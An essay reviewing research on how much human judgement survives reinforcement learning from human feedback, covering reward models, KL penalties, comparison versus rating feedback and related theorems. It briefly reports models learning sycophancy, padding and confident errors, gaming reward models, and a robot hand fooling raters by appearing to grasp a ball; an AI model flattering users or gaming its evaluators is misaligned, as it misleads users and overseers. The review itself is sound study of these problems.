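# What limits the transmission of human judgement through reinforcement learning from human feedback

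## How does training on human feedback work, and where could judgement be lost?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers use it mostly on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare samples of a model's writing, developers train a second model to predict which samples people will choose, and the first model then learns by trial and error to write text that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised the method in 2017 with simulated robots and Atari games, and by 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all using it on their chatbots. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for success but most people can recognise a good result.

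Language models trained with RLHF follow instructions better and make up fewer facts, but they also flatter their users, pad their answers and state mistakes with confidence. Researchers disagree about what causes these faults. The signal explanation is that they come from the kind of feedback developers collect, usually a choice between two answers. The structure explanation is that they come from how training uses feedback, whatever its kind. The human judgements may also have been poor to begin with.

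### From a prompt to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the whole process for InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT. GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet. If a user asked it why bread rises and wanted an answer a child could follow, it might well have continued with more questions. OpenAI therefore hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to roughly 13,000 such prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers.

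That produced a usable starting policy (a policy is a model seen as a rule for choosing outputs). Writing answers by hand is slow, so the contractors moved on to comparing answers. For each prompt, the model wrote between four and nine answers and a contractor ranked them. Ranking four answers gives six comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the comparisons accumulated quickly. This stage covered about 33,000 prompts. Comparisons are appealing, according to Lambert in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, because both people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

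The reward model is another copy of GPT-3, with six billion parameters, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. OpenAI fitted it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians use for paired contests such as chess games. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

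If A and B have equal scores, the reward model predicts that 50% of choices will go to A. That rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher, 88% if it scores 2 points higher, and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. During training, the reward model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the contractor's actual choice. If the contractor picked answer A about the bread, the penalty is 0.31 for a reward model that scored A one point above B, and 1.31 for one that scored A one point below B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce these penalties.

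The formula uses only the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction, so we cannot tell from the scores whether the better of two answers is any good. The gap also reflects how often people choose A, not how much better they think it is.

No person takes part in the last step. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the episode ends; an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then shifts the policy's parameters towards answers that score well. Left unchecked, this can end badly. Language models under such training often drift into nonsense that happens to score highly, as Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note in their survey of the method's flaws.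 The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The policy's objective is then to maximise the average, over prompts x and its own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

π(y|x) is the probability the current policy gives the answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting policy gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely as at the start loses about 0.3 points.

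The choice of β strongly affects whose judgement survives. In the ideal solution to this objective, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). Take two answers about bread that were equally likely at the start, with a reward gap of 1, so that 73% of people prefer the first. With β at 1, the trained policy gives the first answer 73% of the time, matching people's preferences. With β at 0.1, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to one, so the model almost never gives the answer that 27% of people prefer. Real training may stop well short of the ideal solution, but Casper and colleagues do report that this kind of training makes a model's outputs less varied. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the KL penalty a heuristic and adds that the right β depends on the problem.

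InstructGPT nonetheless clearly succeeded by its own measure. The contractors preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. On tasks where answers should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The InstructGPT models still gave long, hedging answers to simple questions and sometimes accepted a false premise.

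Practice has changed since 2022, but developers still use human comparisons. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, still calls RLHF the dominant method of tuning models to people's preferences. Direct preference optimisation, a related method that fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model, is increasingly popular. Many developers now use AI models as judges alongside or instead of people, and Lambert writes that the exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. Companies also pay people to write prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Human comparisons remain expensive (a small contract costs about $500,000), and as of 2026 no developer of an open model had released both its full human comparison data and the method used to collect them.

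### Judgement, preference and the faults to explain

Judgement is the ability to tell better from worse in cases that no rule settles, including new ones. A preference between two answers is one piece of evidence about it, often a weak one. If the contractor picks the shorter explanation of bread, she may think a child would lose patience with the longer one, she may have spotted a mistake about yeast in it, or she may be in a hurry, but the recorded choice is the same in every case.

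Spizzirri (2025) goes further in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that a choice can come from ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, and that no number of further choices will show which. That seems too strong when applied to many everyday reasons for choosing. If the same contractor prefers long answers for adults and short ones for children, haste is probably not the reason. The argument is more persuasive about the gap between what people choose and what they ought to choose, since people can consistently choose badly.

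What counts as a loss also depends on why the developer collects feedback. Coyne distinguishes three roles for the people who give it. They may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence about some fact (whether an answer is true, say, or offensive by community standards), or have authority to decide how a system should behave, as representatives of the public. In the first two roles, a rater can be wrong, and training can lose something the rater knew. When raters have authority, their choice settles the matter, much as a vote does, and the main concern is whether their choices are counted fairly. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only that their procedure fits a model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and did not equate these preferences with human values.

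Four faults recur in the literature. Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of the truth. Padding is extra length that wins approval without adding content. Confident error is a wrong answer given in an assured tone, which people rate highly when they miss the mistake. Poor generalisation means that a reward model or a policy that did well on familiar prompts goes wrong on unfamiliar ones. RLHF may not be the sole cause of any of these faults. Casper and colleagues point out that models also flatter users before any feedback training, and that it is unclear how much RLHF is to blame.

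Their survey sorts the problems by the stage at which they arise: gathering the feedback, fitting the reward model, or training the policy. A short fourth group covers how the reward model and policy interact. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if fully solving it would require another method. Their headings cover 23 problems, ten of them fundamental. The fundamental problems include the difficulty people have in evaluating hard tasks and the trade-off between how rich feedback is and how efficiently it can be collected. The tractable ones include the problems of training on old data with an outdated reward model. By that sorting, the feedback signal looks like the deeper problem. However, they describe the line between the categories as soft, and none of the 23 headings deals with training in which actions have no lasting consequences,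 or with how easily later training can undo the results.

### The rival explanations

The signal explanation is that a comparison carries too little of the contractor's judgement, and later steps cannot restore what is missing. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) extends this claim to all human signals, including written demonstrations. If human labels lose information about the right answer, the error of a model that learns only from them stays above some fixed floor, however much data and computing power it gets. Outside information, such as the result of running a program or looking up a document, can lower or remove that floor.

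The theorem establishes less than this suggests. It assumes that the model which best fits human feedback is worse than the best possible model by some margin greater than zero, and the floor in its conclusion is that same margin. The size of the margin in practice is an empirical question, and the paper's test on real preference data does little to answer it. Random guessing would pick the answer that people preferred 50% of the time. Small reward models picked it 40% to 44% of the time after training on human labels alone, and 44% to 47% with the best mix of human and machine signals.

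Spizzirri states the structure explanation most clearly, arguing that any fixed training target, whether a reward function or a list of written principles, will eventually do harm. The trouble starts at "closure", when the target stops updating. For example, raters might reward transparency when that means giving clear explanations, and a later model might learn to give clear explanations that do not match how it works. The old ratings cannot distinguish clear explanations from accurate ones, because raters had not needed to. Spizzirri accepts fixed targets for bounded tools under outside supervision but worries about using them for autonomous systems. The paper proposes instead a system whose values form under continuing social and "consequential pressure", and leaves open whether anyone can build one.

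Spizzirri argues that retraining on new preference data would not solve the problem, because people would express the new preferences in the old concepts. This is in tension with the transparency example, which illustrates that people do revise their concepts. A remedy that depends on continuous revision also has to assume that they can.

Critics who call RLHF static or reversible may have any of five properties in mind, and each calls for a different change.

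| Property | What it means | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed data | Training reuses judgements that people made once, on an earlier policy's outputs | Online training, with new judgements on the current policy's outputs |
| Fixed reward model | The same predictor of human approval supplies the scores throughout | Retraining the reward model as the policy changes |
| Frozen weights | The model's parameters stop changing at release | Continued learning from people who use the model |
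| Resettable episode | Everything returns to its starting state after each attempt, so no action has a lasting cost | Training in which mistakes carry forward |
| Removable effect | A little further training can undo what the feedback taught | Training that makes the effect resist later changes |

These properties can occur separately. A chess program can learn from an endless supply of new games while every game starts from the same board, and training on a fixed set of data could in principle have effects that are hard to remove. "Static training" in the full sense combines the first three rows, and RLHF as companies practise it does not always fit that description. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can repeat the comparison and training steps indefinitely, though most of their own comparisons came from the policies they had trained on demonstrations. Meta gathered feedback for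 its Llama 2 model in 14 stages, according to Lambert. Episodes in InstructGPT, however, were fully resettable, since each consisted of one prompt, one answer and one score. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the feedback training used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training, which makes a shallow, removable effect plausible but does not demonstrate it.

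Updating the reward model does not always help. When developers retrain it on the policy's own outputs, the policy influences the model that will later score it. *Explaining And Preventing Alignment Collapse In Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that the standard method of retraining can fail as a result.

Some criticisms fit both explanations. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) objects that raters judge an answer before anyone has acted on it, so advice that reads well but turns out badly still earns a good rating. The fault could be a poor signal, because the rating lacks information about the outcome, or the structure of the process, because it doesn't wait for the outcome. Having the person who took the advice rate it later would address both complaints, so even if this worked, we wouldn't know which explanation was right.

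The third possibility is that there was little sound judgement to transmit. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, make up preferences on the spot, and read the same question in different ways. Developers seldom check for these problems, and most major RLHF papers do not report in their methods how often raters agreed with one another, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026). Ouyang and colleagues did report it. Their contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, who had contributed no training data and taken no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. That much agreement is unlikely if the ratings were only noise, but raters can also agree because they are all swayed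 by confident prose.

Experiments could in principle separate these explanations. If the signal is the problem, the same raters should produce a better model when they give richer feedback, with the rest of the training unchanged. If the structure is the problem, plain comparisons should work much better once the training changes in one of the ways the table lists. If the raters' judgements are the problem, neither change will help much until the raters have more knowledge or time. More than one of these explanations may be true.

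Echo Liu's preprint *The Philosophical Impossibility of Value Alignment* (2026) rejects both continuous updating and richer data as repairs. Liu argues that updating would fall short because values change with time and society, so there is no stable set of correct values for training to approach, and because widely used models alter the values their developers then try to measure. More data, more raters and inputs beyond text would not be enough either, in Liu's account, because human judgement rests on having a body, a past and the capacity to bear consequences, and language cannot convey these.

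The hazard in the argument about moving values is real, but it does not follow that judgement cannot be transmitted. Parents and teachers also shape the values they hope to pass on, and they do much of this in words. If loss in language ruled out any transmission of judgement, it would also rule out much ordinary teaching. InstructGPT's results also look like partial transmission.

In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) observe that researchers usually attribute RLHF's poor results to offline data, meaning a fixed set of old comparisons. They prove that RLHF can fail even if the developer has unlimited computing power and unlimited error-free comparisons, gathered online. For any pretrained model and any method of learning from comparisons, there is some goal on which the trained model falls far short of the best one available, because comparisons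 give only the order of the answers and not how far apart they are. They call this limit "orthogonal" to the one that comes from offline data.

The proof concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often an ordinary goal would be affected. Its idealised conditions also remove only some of the properties in the table. Each query still gets one answer and a verdict with no lasting consequences, and the proof does not address whether later training could undo the result. The theorem therefore shows that fresh comparisons would not always be enough, but it does not refute the rest of the structure explanation.

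## How much of a judgement can a comparison carry?

Suppose a contractor compares three answers without making a mistake, and the answers are truly worth 10, 9 and 0. Her comparisons record only that she prefers the first to the second and the second to the third. She would make the same choices if the answers were worth 10, 1 and 0.

Now suppose the model can either give the middle answer every time or toss a coin between the best and the worst, which is worth 5 on average. The model should give the middle answer if that answer is worth 9, and toss the coin if it is worth only 1. The developer cannot tell from the comparisons which value is right, and more comparisons of the same three answers would not help.

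Language models face gambles like this whenever they can't predict whether an approach will work. A bold style of answer might be excellent on half of all prompts and useless on the rest, while a cautious style is decent on every prompt.

### Order without size

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves this with a very similar case. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or a risky one that loses 10 half the time and otherwise wins a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9, yet error-free comparisons rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases.

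This problem arises because people are comparing outcomes. The same paper shows that if they compared the decisions themselves (to gamble or to play safe), error-free choices would be enough to find the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) likewise finds that choices between gambles determine everything about the rewards that affects which policy is best. Raters in RLHF usually see only one finished answer from each of the two sources they are comparing, which is more like seeing how a single bet turned out.

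The same gap appears when a developer has to trade quality on one prompt against quality on another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, describe two models that answer three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100 units. Model B improves the spelling and style on the other two, worth 0.2 units each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although Model A is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only comparisons can always pick the best available model.

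Training does make such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons while they trained a model with direct preference optimisation. The model's average fit to people's choices improved, but its fit got worse on 27% of the prompts. The comparisons contained no information about whether those were the right prompts to do worse on.

Zhao and colleagues, whose worst-case theorem also concerns missing sizes, give a more practical example. A reasoning model backtracks when it stops to check its work and sometimes starts again. Backtracking makes answers longer and is unnecessary on most problems, but the model cannot reliably tell beforehand which problems will need it. Like the middle answer worth 9, backtracking often loses a single comparison to a clean, direct solution but may do best over many problems.

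One test of whether comparisons discourage backtracking used 50 reasoning and mathematics questions, pairing a correct answer that backtracked with a correct answer that did not. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. The test left out cases in which backtracking corrects an answer that would otherwise be wrong. It therefore shows how comparisons could discourage a useful habit, but not how much human raters' comparisons do so.

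The loss in their theorem depends on how many distinct strategies a model learned before feedback training. On the worst goal, the best reachable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of that number. They also cite a result from voting theory showing that a few numerical judgements, such as flags on especially bad answers, can limit the loss to a constant factor.

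### What disagreement reveals

Real raters make mistakes, and how often they do can show how much better one answer is than another. Suppose the contractor's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with values measured in the same units as its scores. She then picks the better answer 73% of the time when the two are worth 10 and 9, and 99.99% of the time when they are worth 10 and 1. If she made each comparison many times, the developer could infer the size of each gap from her error rate.

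Skalse and colleagues point out that comparisons with this kind of error therefore leave less ambiguity than perfect ones. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) adds that if raters can see everything the AI did, such comparisons determine the best policy, even when they don't determine the reward exactly.

This only works if the developer knows how the chance of a mistake depends on the gap. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies "very heavily" on the exact form of the errors, and there are good reasons to doubt the usual formula. Whitfill and Slocum show that how often people choose one answer over another can reflect how easy the difference is to see, rather than how much it matters. In their example, nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone would also prefer sound medical advice to dangerous advice.

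Zhao and colleagues consider another plausible formula, in which raters choose each answer with a probability proportional to its worth. A rater would then prefer a medical answer worth 90 to one worth 10 in 90% of choices, and would prefer a limerick worth 9 to one worth 1 just as often. The rater's errors depend only on the ratio of two values on the same prompt, so they cannot be used to tell which prompt matters more. The theorem still holds for raters like this, so noise does not always supply the missing sizes.

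Whitfill and Slocum also tried to check the formula against data. They asked people how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the formula's bell-shaped curve predicts, with fewer extreme values. I don't put much weight on this mismatch, because the formula describes the errors people make on one pair, and the amounts came from thousands of different pairs.

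Preference datasets usually contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, so they don't show how often a rater would change her mind. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from similar pairs, but those comparisons generally come from different people. If 73% of choices favour one style of answer, everyone may slightly prefer it, or 73% of people may strongly prefer it while the rest strongly dislike it.

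### When raters differ

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not part of the reward model's input. It could be the rater's income, the instructions she received or the day of the week.

Their example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to American universities. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which support students from low-income families. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from reading about the grants and the other 20% gain 20 units, the information is worth 3.2 units per user on average. But four out of five comparisons favour the response without it, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

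When there are more than two answers, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues prove for unlimited data in which every pair appears equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of choices it wins against each of the others. This ranking can be wrong even if the majority favours the more valuable answer in every pair. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from pooled comparisons.

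Pooling does no harm if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. It causes trouble when some answers divide people much more than others, because the Borda count gives little extra weight to strong feelings. That hurts the low-income students, but it could also protect everyone else from a small group with extreme demands. Pooling may also give raters who understand the system a reason to misreport their preferences.

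The researchers found hidden context in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters were instructed to choose the more helpful answer for half of the data and the less harmful one for the other half, but the reward model is not given the instruction they followed. The researchers tested several reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agreed with raters about helpfulness |
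|---|---|---|
| Trained on helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Trained on harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Trained on both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Trained on both, with a range of scores and a cautious ranking | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row predicts a range of possible scores for each answer and ranks answers by the bottom of the range. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it ranks low. The model's result depends on this cautious ranking, since the same model preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time when it ranked answers in the ordinary way. These results describe only the reward models, which were not used to train a chatbot.

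The developer could also have removed this hidden context by recording which instruction each rater followed, while still asking raters only for comparisons. Part of the apparent weakness of comparisons therefore arises because the developer didn't keep information it already had.

Differences between people are harder to handle when each person gives only one comparison. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that every user follows the Bradley–Terry formula, but with different values. Suppose each user would pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99.3% of the time. Even with unlimited users, there are cases in which the best policy gives people about 2.5 times as much value, on average, as any method can achieve from one comparison per user. Many comparisons from each user would reveal their values and remove the problem.

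Standard RLHF can do far worse than this minimum, particularly when a limit on KL divergence keeps the policy near its starting point. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses the same comparisons to look for a policy that no rival beats in head-to-head choices, and it has the lowest worst-case loss possible in this setting. Part of the loss in Gölz and colleagues' analysis therefore comes from how training uses the feedback. This fits the structure explanation in its broadest sense, but it doesn't involve fixed data or lasting consequences.

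### The error-floor theorem

Rodriguez Dominguez derives an error floor for all human signals by treating feedback as a lossy channel. Each prompt has a true answer, a person turns that answer into a signal (a label, a ranking or a written demonstration), and the learner sees only the prompt and the signal. The channel can lose information through random slips, consistent bias, and compression, which happens when people give the same signal for things that differ.

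The theorem has three main assumptions:

1. Everything the learner finds out about the true answers comes through people.
2. As the data grow, training finds a model that fits the human signals as well as any available model can.
3. Every model that fits the human signals best is worse on the true answers than the best available model, by at least some gap γ greater than zero.

Rodriguez Dominguez concludes that the trained model's extra error never falls below γ in the long run. Under the second assumption, the trained models approach the ones that best fit the human signals. Under the third, all of those best-fitting models are worse than the best available model by at least γ. A continuity condition then ensures that the trained models can't stay better than the models they approach.

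As noted earlier, the third assumption already contains the theorem's conclusion. The proof never uses the first assumption. The same argument would apply to a model trained on readings from a faulty thermometer, so it is not specific to human feedback.

Whether there is a gap depends on what kind of information is lost. Random mistakes need not cause one, because a flexible enough model can average them out if they are independent and raters are right more often than not on every prompt. Compression, where raters give the same label to cases that differ, is more serious. Suppose raters approve both sound and flawed proofs that read equally well, and 30% of the proofs they approve are flawed. A learner that has only their approval to go on will misclassify at least 30% of these proofs, however many ratings it gets. Rodriguez Dominguez includes a version of this argument, and it is the most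 convincing part of the theory.

The paper restates the theorem in six mathematical frameworks of varying quality. In the information theory version, it correctly observes that a model cannot learn more about the truth than its signals contain, but then assumes that the signals contain too little. The RLHF version is false as stated. Under it, if human bias varies between policies, the policy people like best must be worse than the truly best one. But if people overrate only the best policy, their bias varies and they still choose correctly.

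A more obvious problem with the main experiments is that their reward models picked people's preferred answer less than half the time. These small models were trained on 1,000 comparisons from a version of HH-RLHF and tested on 300 others. The standard reward models that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained on helpfulness data, alone or combined with the harmlessness data, scored 68% to 73% on helpfulness comparisons.

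A lack of information would push accuracy towards 50%, not below it. A model that scores 40% would score 60% if it reversed every choice, so a fault in the set-up, such as swapped labels, seems more likely than a limit on human feedback. The models also seem to have learned very little from the labels. When the experimenter randomly flipped 40% of them, the smallest model's accuracy fell only from 39.9% to 38.9%.

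The results don't show a clear floor either. When trained on human labels alone, the largest model's accuracy rose from 35% to 46% as the training data grew from 2,000 to 16,000 comparisons. At 8,000 comparisons, human labels alone did slightly better than the mixed signal for all three models.

Another experiment tested whether supervision could identify the correct one of two solutions to problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Human supervision alone identified it 69.6% of the time, and adding an outside signal, whether the solution matched the answer key, raised this to 100%. Checkable results can add information that people lack, but this check requires the answer to be available already.

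### Biased feedback and the cost of asking

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, asks how many queries a learner would need if feedback were biased on only some prompts. Let α be the share of prompts affected. On those prompts, raters choose one particular answer with probability 1/2 + ε, and on all others they choose either answer with equal probability. The learner has to work out which of two possible worlds it is in. The worlds differ only in which answer is right on the affected prompts, and acting on the wrong one incurs a loss of γ.

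After n queries, Gaikwad's lower bound on the expected loss in the less favourable world is

(γ/4) · e^(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε), or roughly 8ε² when ε is small.

If a flag marks the affected prompts, the learner can bring the loss down to a target η with at most

(1/(2αε²)) · log(γ/η) queries.

If α = 1% and ε = 0.1, raters lean 60 to 40 on one prompt in a hundred. For a target loss of 1% of γ, the first bound requires at least 4,000 queries. The second puts the number needed at no more than about 23,000, but this counts every prompt the learner draws, and raters need to compare answers on only about 230 of them. Both bounds grow in proportion to 1/(αε²), so halving ε roughly quadruples the number of queries needed.

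These bounds don't establish how much the flag helps, because one is a minimum and the other a maximum. The definition of the two worlds is also flawed. Raters pick the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in the first world and 1/2 − ε in the second, but the better answer also changes, so the two differences cancel out. For example, if A is better in the first world and raters choose it 60% of the time, then in the second world B is better and raters choose it 40% of the time, so they still choose A 60% of the time.

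The labels are therefore identical in the two worlds, so no number of queries could tell the worlds apart, and a flag wouldn't help either. The bounds do work if raters favour A in the first world and B in the second, but then they favour the better answer in both, and their feedback is weak rather than biased. A learner facing real bias would have to know the direction of the bias.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) studies how to model what raters believe about an AI's behaviour, so that developers can interpret their feedback. In an early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, and raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. A developer who knew that these raters believed the hand had grasped the ball could count their approval in favour of grasping.

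Lang and Forré describe each belief as a list of features, such as "grasped the ball", with a strength for each. They prove that the developer can recover the raters' values completely if the raters' beliefs are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. To do this, the developer needs a good model of what raters believe. Lang and Forré also assume that raters give numerical scores without error. They suggest using AI models to approximate the raters' beliefs, but do not test the idea.

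### Where comparisons do best

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops when feedback is unlimited. The paper studies a teacher who knows the true reward and chooses feedback to convey it to a learner. It measures ambiguity by the volume of reward functions that remain consistent with the feedback.

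The proof is that the teacher could express each of the other kinds of feedback as a comparison. A demonstration shows that the demonstrated route is at least as good as any other from the same starting point. A correction shows that one route is better than another from the same start, and an emergency stop shows that stopping was better than continuing. Comparisons can also rank two mediocre routes, or two routes with different starting points, which the other kinds of feedback may leave unranked.

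The result depends on the assumptions that feedback is unlimited and free of error, that the teacher can compare any two routes, and that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows. It also depends on at least one comparison adding something that the other feedback does not imply; otherwise, comparisons could lose their advantage. With only five pieces of feedback of each kind, demonstrations left the least ambiguity, because one demonstration implies many comparisons.

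These findings are consistent with the examples of missing sizes, because Larian and colleagues contrast comparisons with demonstrations, corrections and stops, whereas Whitfill and Slocum, and Zhao and colleagues, contrast them with numerical judgements. With the weighted sum, order also gives some information about size. If a route past one diamond beats a route past three coins, then a diamond is worth more than three coins, and further comparisons can narrow the range of possible ratios. But a rater who compares two medical answers and, separately, two limericks never has to weigh the medical answers against the limericks.

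Even unlimited feedback may not determine the reward function if it all comes from one environment. Larian and colleagues prove that some differences between reward functions affect no choices in one maze but do affect choices in another. It also matters which comparisons are used. In a simulated maze with lava, emergency stops taught the reward better than comparisons between random routes, because stops tended to happen just before the agent entered the lava, while two random routes rarely differed in whether they touched it.

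## Do other kinds of human signal train better models?

Simulations allow a direct test of the signal explanation because the experimenter knows the true reward and can turn it into any kind of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) did this with six kinds of feedback in ten environments. In six, a simulated body learns to run, hop or swim. One is a sweeping task for a robot arm, and three involve driving in traffic.

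| Feedback | What the simulated person provides |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | A stretch of expert behaviour |
| Correction | An improved version of a stretch the agent produced |
| Description | A value for a typical moment (a situation and the action taken in it) |
| Descriptive preference | The better of two typical moments |

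A stretch lasted up to 50 steps, and a typical moment was the average of a cluster of similar moments. For each kind of signal, Metz and colleagues trained a reward model on about 10,000 stretches or clusters, then kept that model fixed while they trained an agent against it.

Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in Swimmer. In three environments, agents trained with some kinds of feedback did as well as the expert agents, which had trained on the true reward. In others, such as Swimmer and Ant (a four-legged body), agents trained with any kind of feedback fell well short of the experts.

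A descriptive preference is also a comparison, so ordinary comparisons can't have done worse only because they don't record how much better one option is. A more likely reason is that descriptions and descriptive preferences each concern a single moment, whereas a rating or ordinary comparison covers up to 50 steps, and the reward model has to infer which of them were good. The experiment did not test this separately.

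A more accurate reward model did not reliably train a better agent. In Ant, the learned rewards correlated closely with the true ones, but the agents still did poorly. In Humanoid, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated weakly with the true rewards, especially those trained on demonstrations. Studies that measure only how well a reward model predicts human choices may therefore provide little evidence about the model that developers would get by training on it.

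Metz and colleagues also added random errors to the feedback. Reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more accuracy than those trained on descriptions, but the agents often still performed surprisingly well. Moderate noise sometimes helped, particularly with corrections. They suspect that noise mostly reverses close judgements, which makes the reward model rely less on fine distinctions.

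Averaging the reward models for all six kinds of signal matched the best single kind in HalfCheetah, a running task, but did no better than the average single kind in Walker2d. In earlier trials on a version of HalfCheetah, every pair that left out corrections did better than either kind alone. Corrections were the weakest kind in those trials, and combinations that included them did worse.

Simulation cannot show which kind of feedback people are good at giving. All six kinds came from the true reward or from agents trained on it, so none was harder to give than another, and the standard of judgement never changed with the question. A real person would struggle to put a value on 10,000 averaged joint positions and motor commands, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect. Their simulated noise is also random, whereas a rater who is swayed by confident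 prose makes the same mistake repeatedly. Because every reward model stayed fixed, the poor results in Ant and Swimmer could come from the lack of updates as easily as from the feedback.

### Ratings and rankings

People seem to apply different standards depending on how they are asked to judge. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to score a small language model's answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, to pick the better of two answers or call them equal. The scores and choices disagreed on 59% of 500 pairs. In one case, people choosing between two answers liked one for being dense and found the other dull, while people scoring them marked the dense answer down.

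The 59% figure overstates the conflict. The two methods favoured opposite answers on only 14% of pairs, and on another 45% one method produced a tie and the other did not. Bansal and colleagues also measured how often one person's choice matched the majority of three others, counting half a match when only one side called a tie, and got 62.7%. By the same rule, scores and choices matched about 63% of the time. Asking for scores instead of choices may therefore have changed the verdicts no more than asking a different person did.

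They then trained reward models on ratings and rankings from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers. Human evaluators compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model. The small model's ordinary answers won 33.9% of the time, those picked with ratings won 39.2%, and those picked with rankings won 45.1%. When the evaluators gave scores instead of choosing, the advantage of rankings disappeared. Ratings then improved the win rate by 5 points and rankings by 4.3. The rankings dataset was also nearly twice as large. A method that learns from choices may look better partly because researchers usually test it by asking evaluators to choose between answers.

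### Feedback on parts of an answer

Raters can also say which parts of an answer are good or bad. Zeqiu Wu and colleagues reported in 2023 that such feedback gives better rewards for training language models. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) instead used such feedback to guide revisions by Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Four annotators read pairs of long answers, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and chose the better answer. The model rewrote its answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time, and then learned to prefer each version to the one before.

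All this took the annotators 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than just choosing the better answer, probably because they had to read both answers carefully either way. Human annotators then compared the trained models' answers. The scores below are Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses into points, as in chess.

| What the model learned from | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No further training | 1383 |
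| Imitating the fully rewritten answers | 1377 |
| Choices between two original answers | 1465 |
| An original answer against one with a single fix | 1525 |
| An original answer against the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewrite | 1634 |

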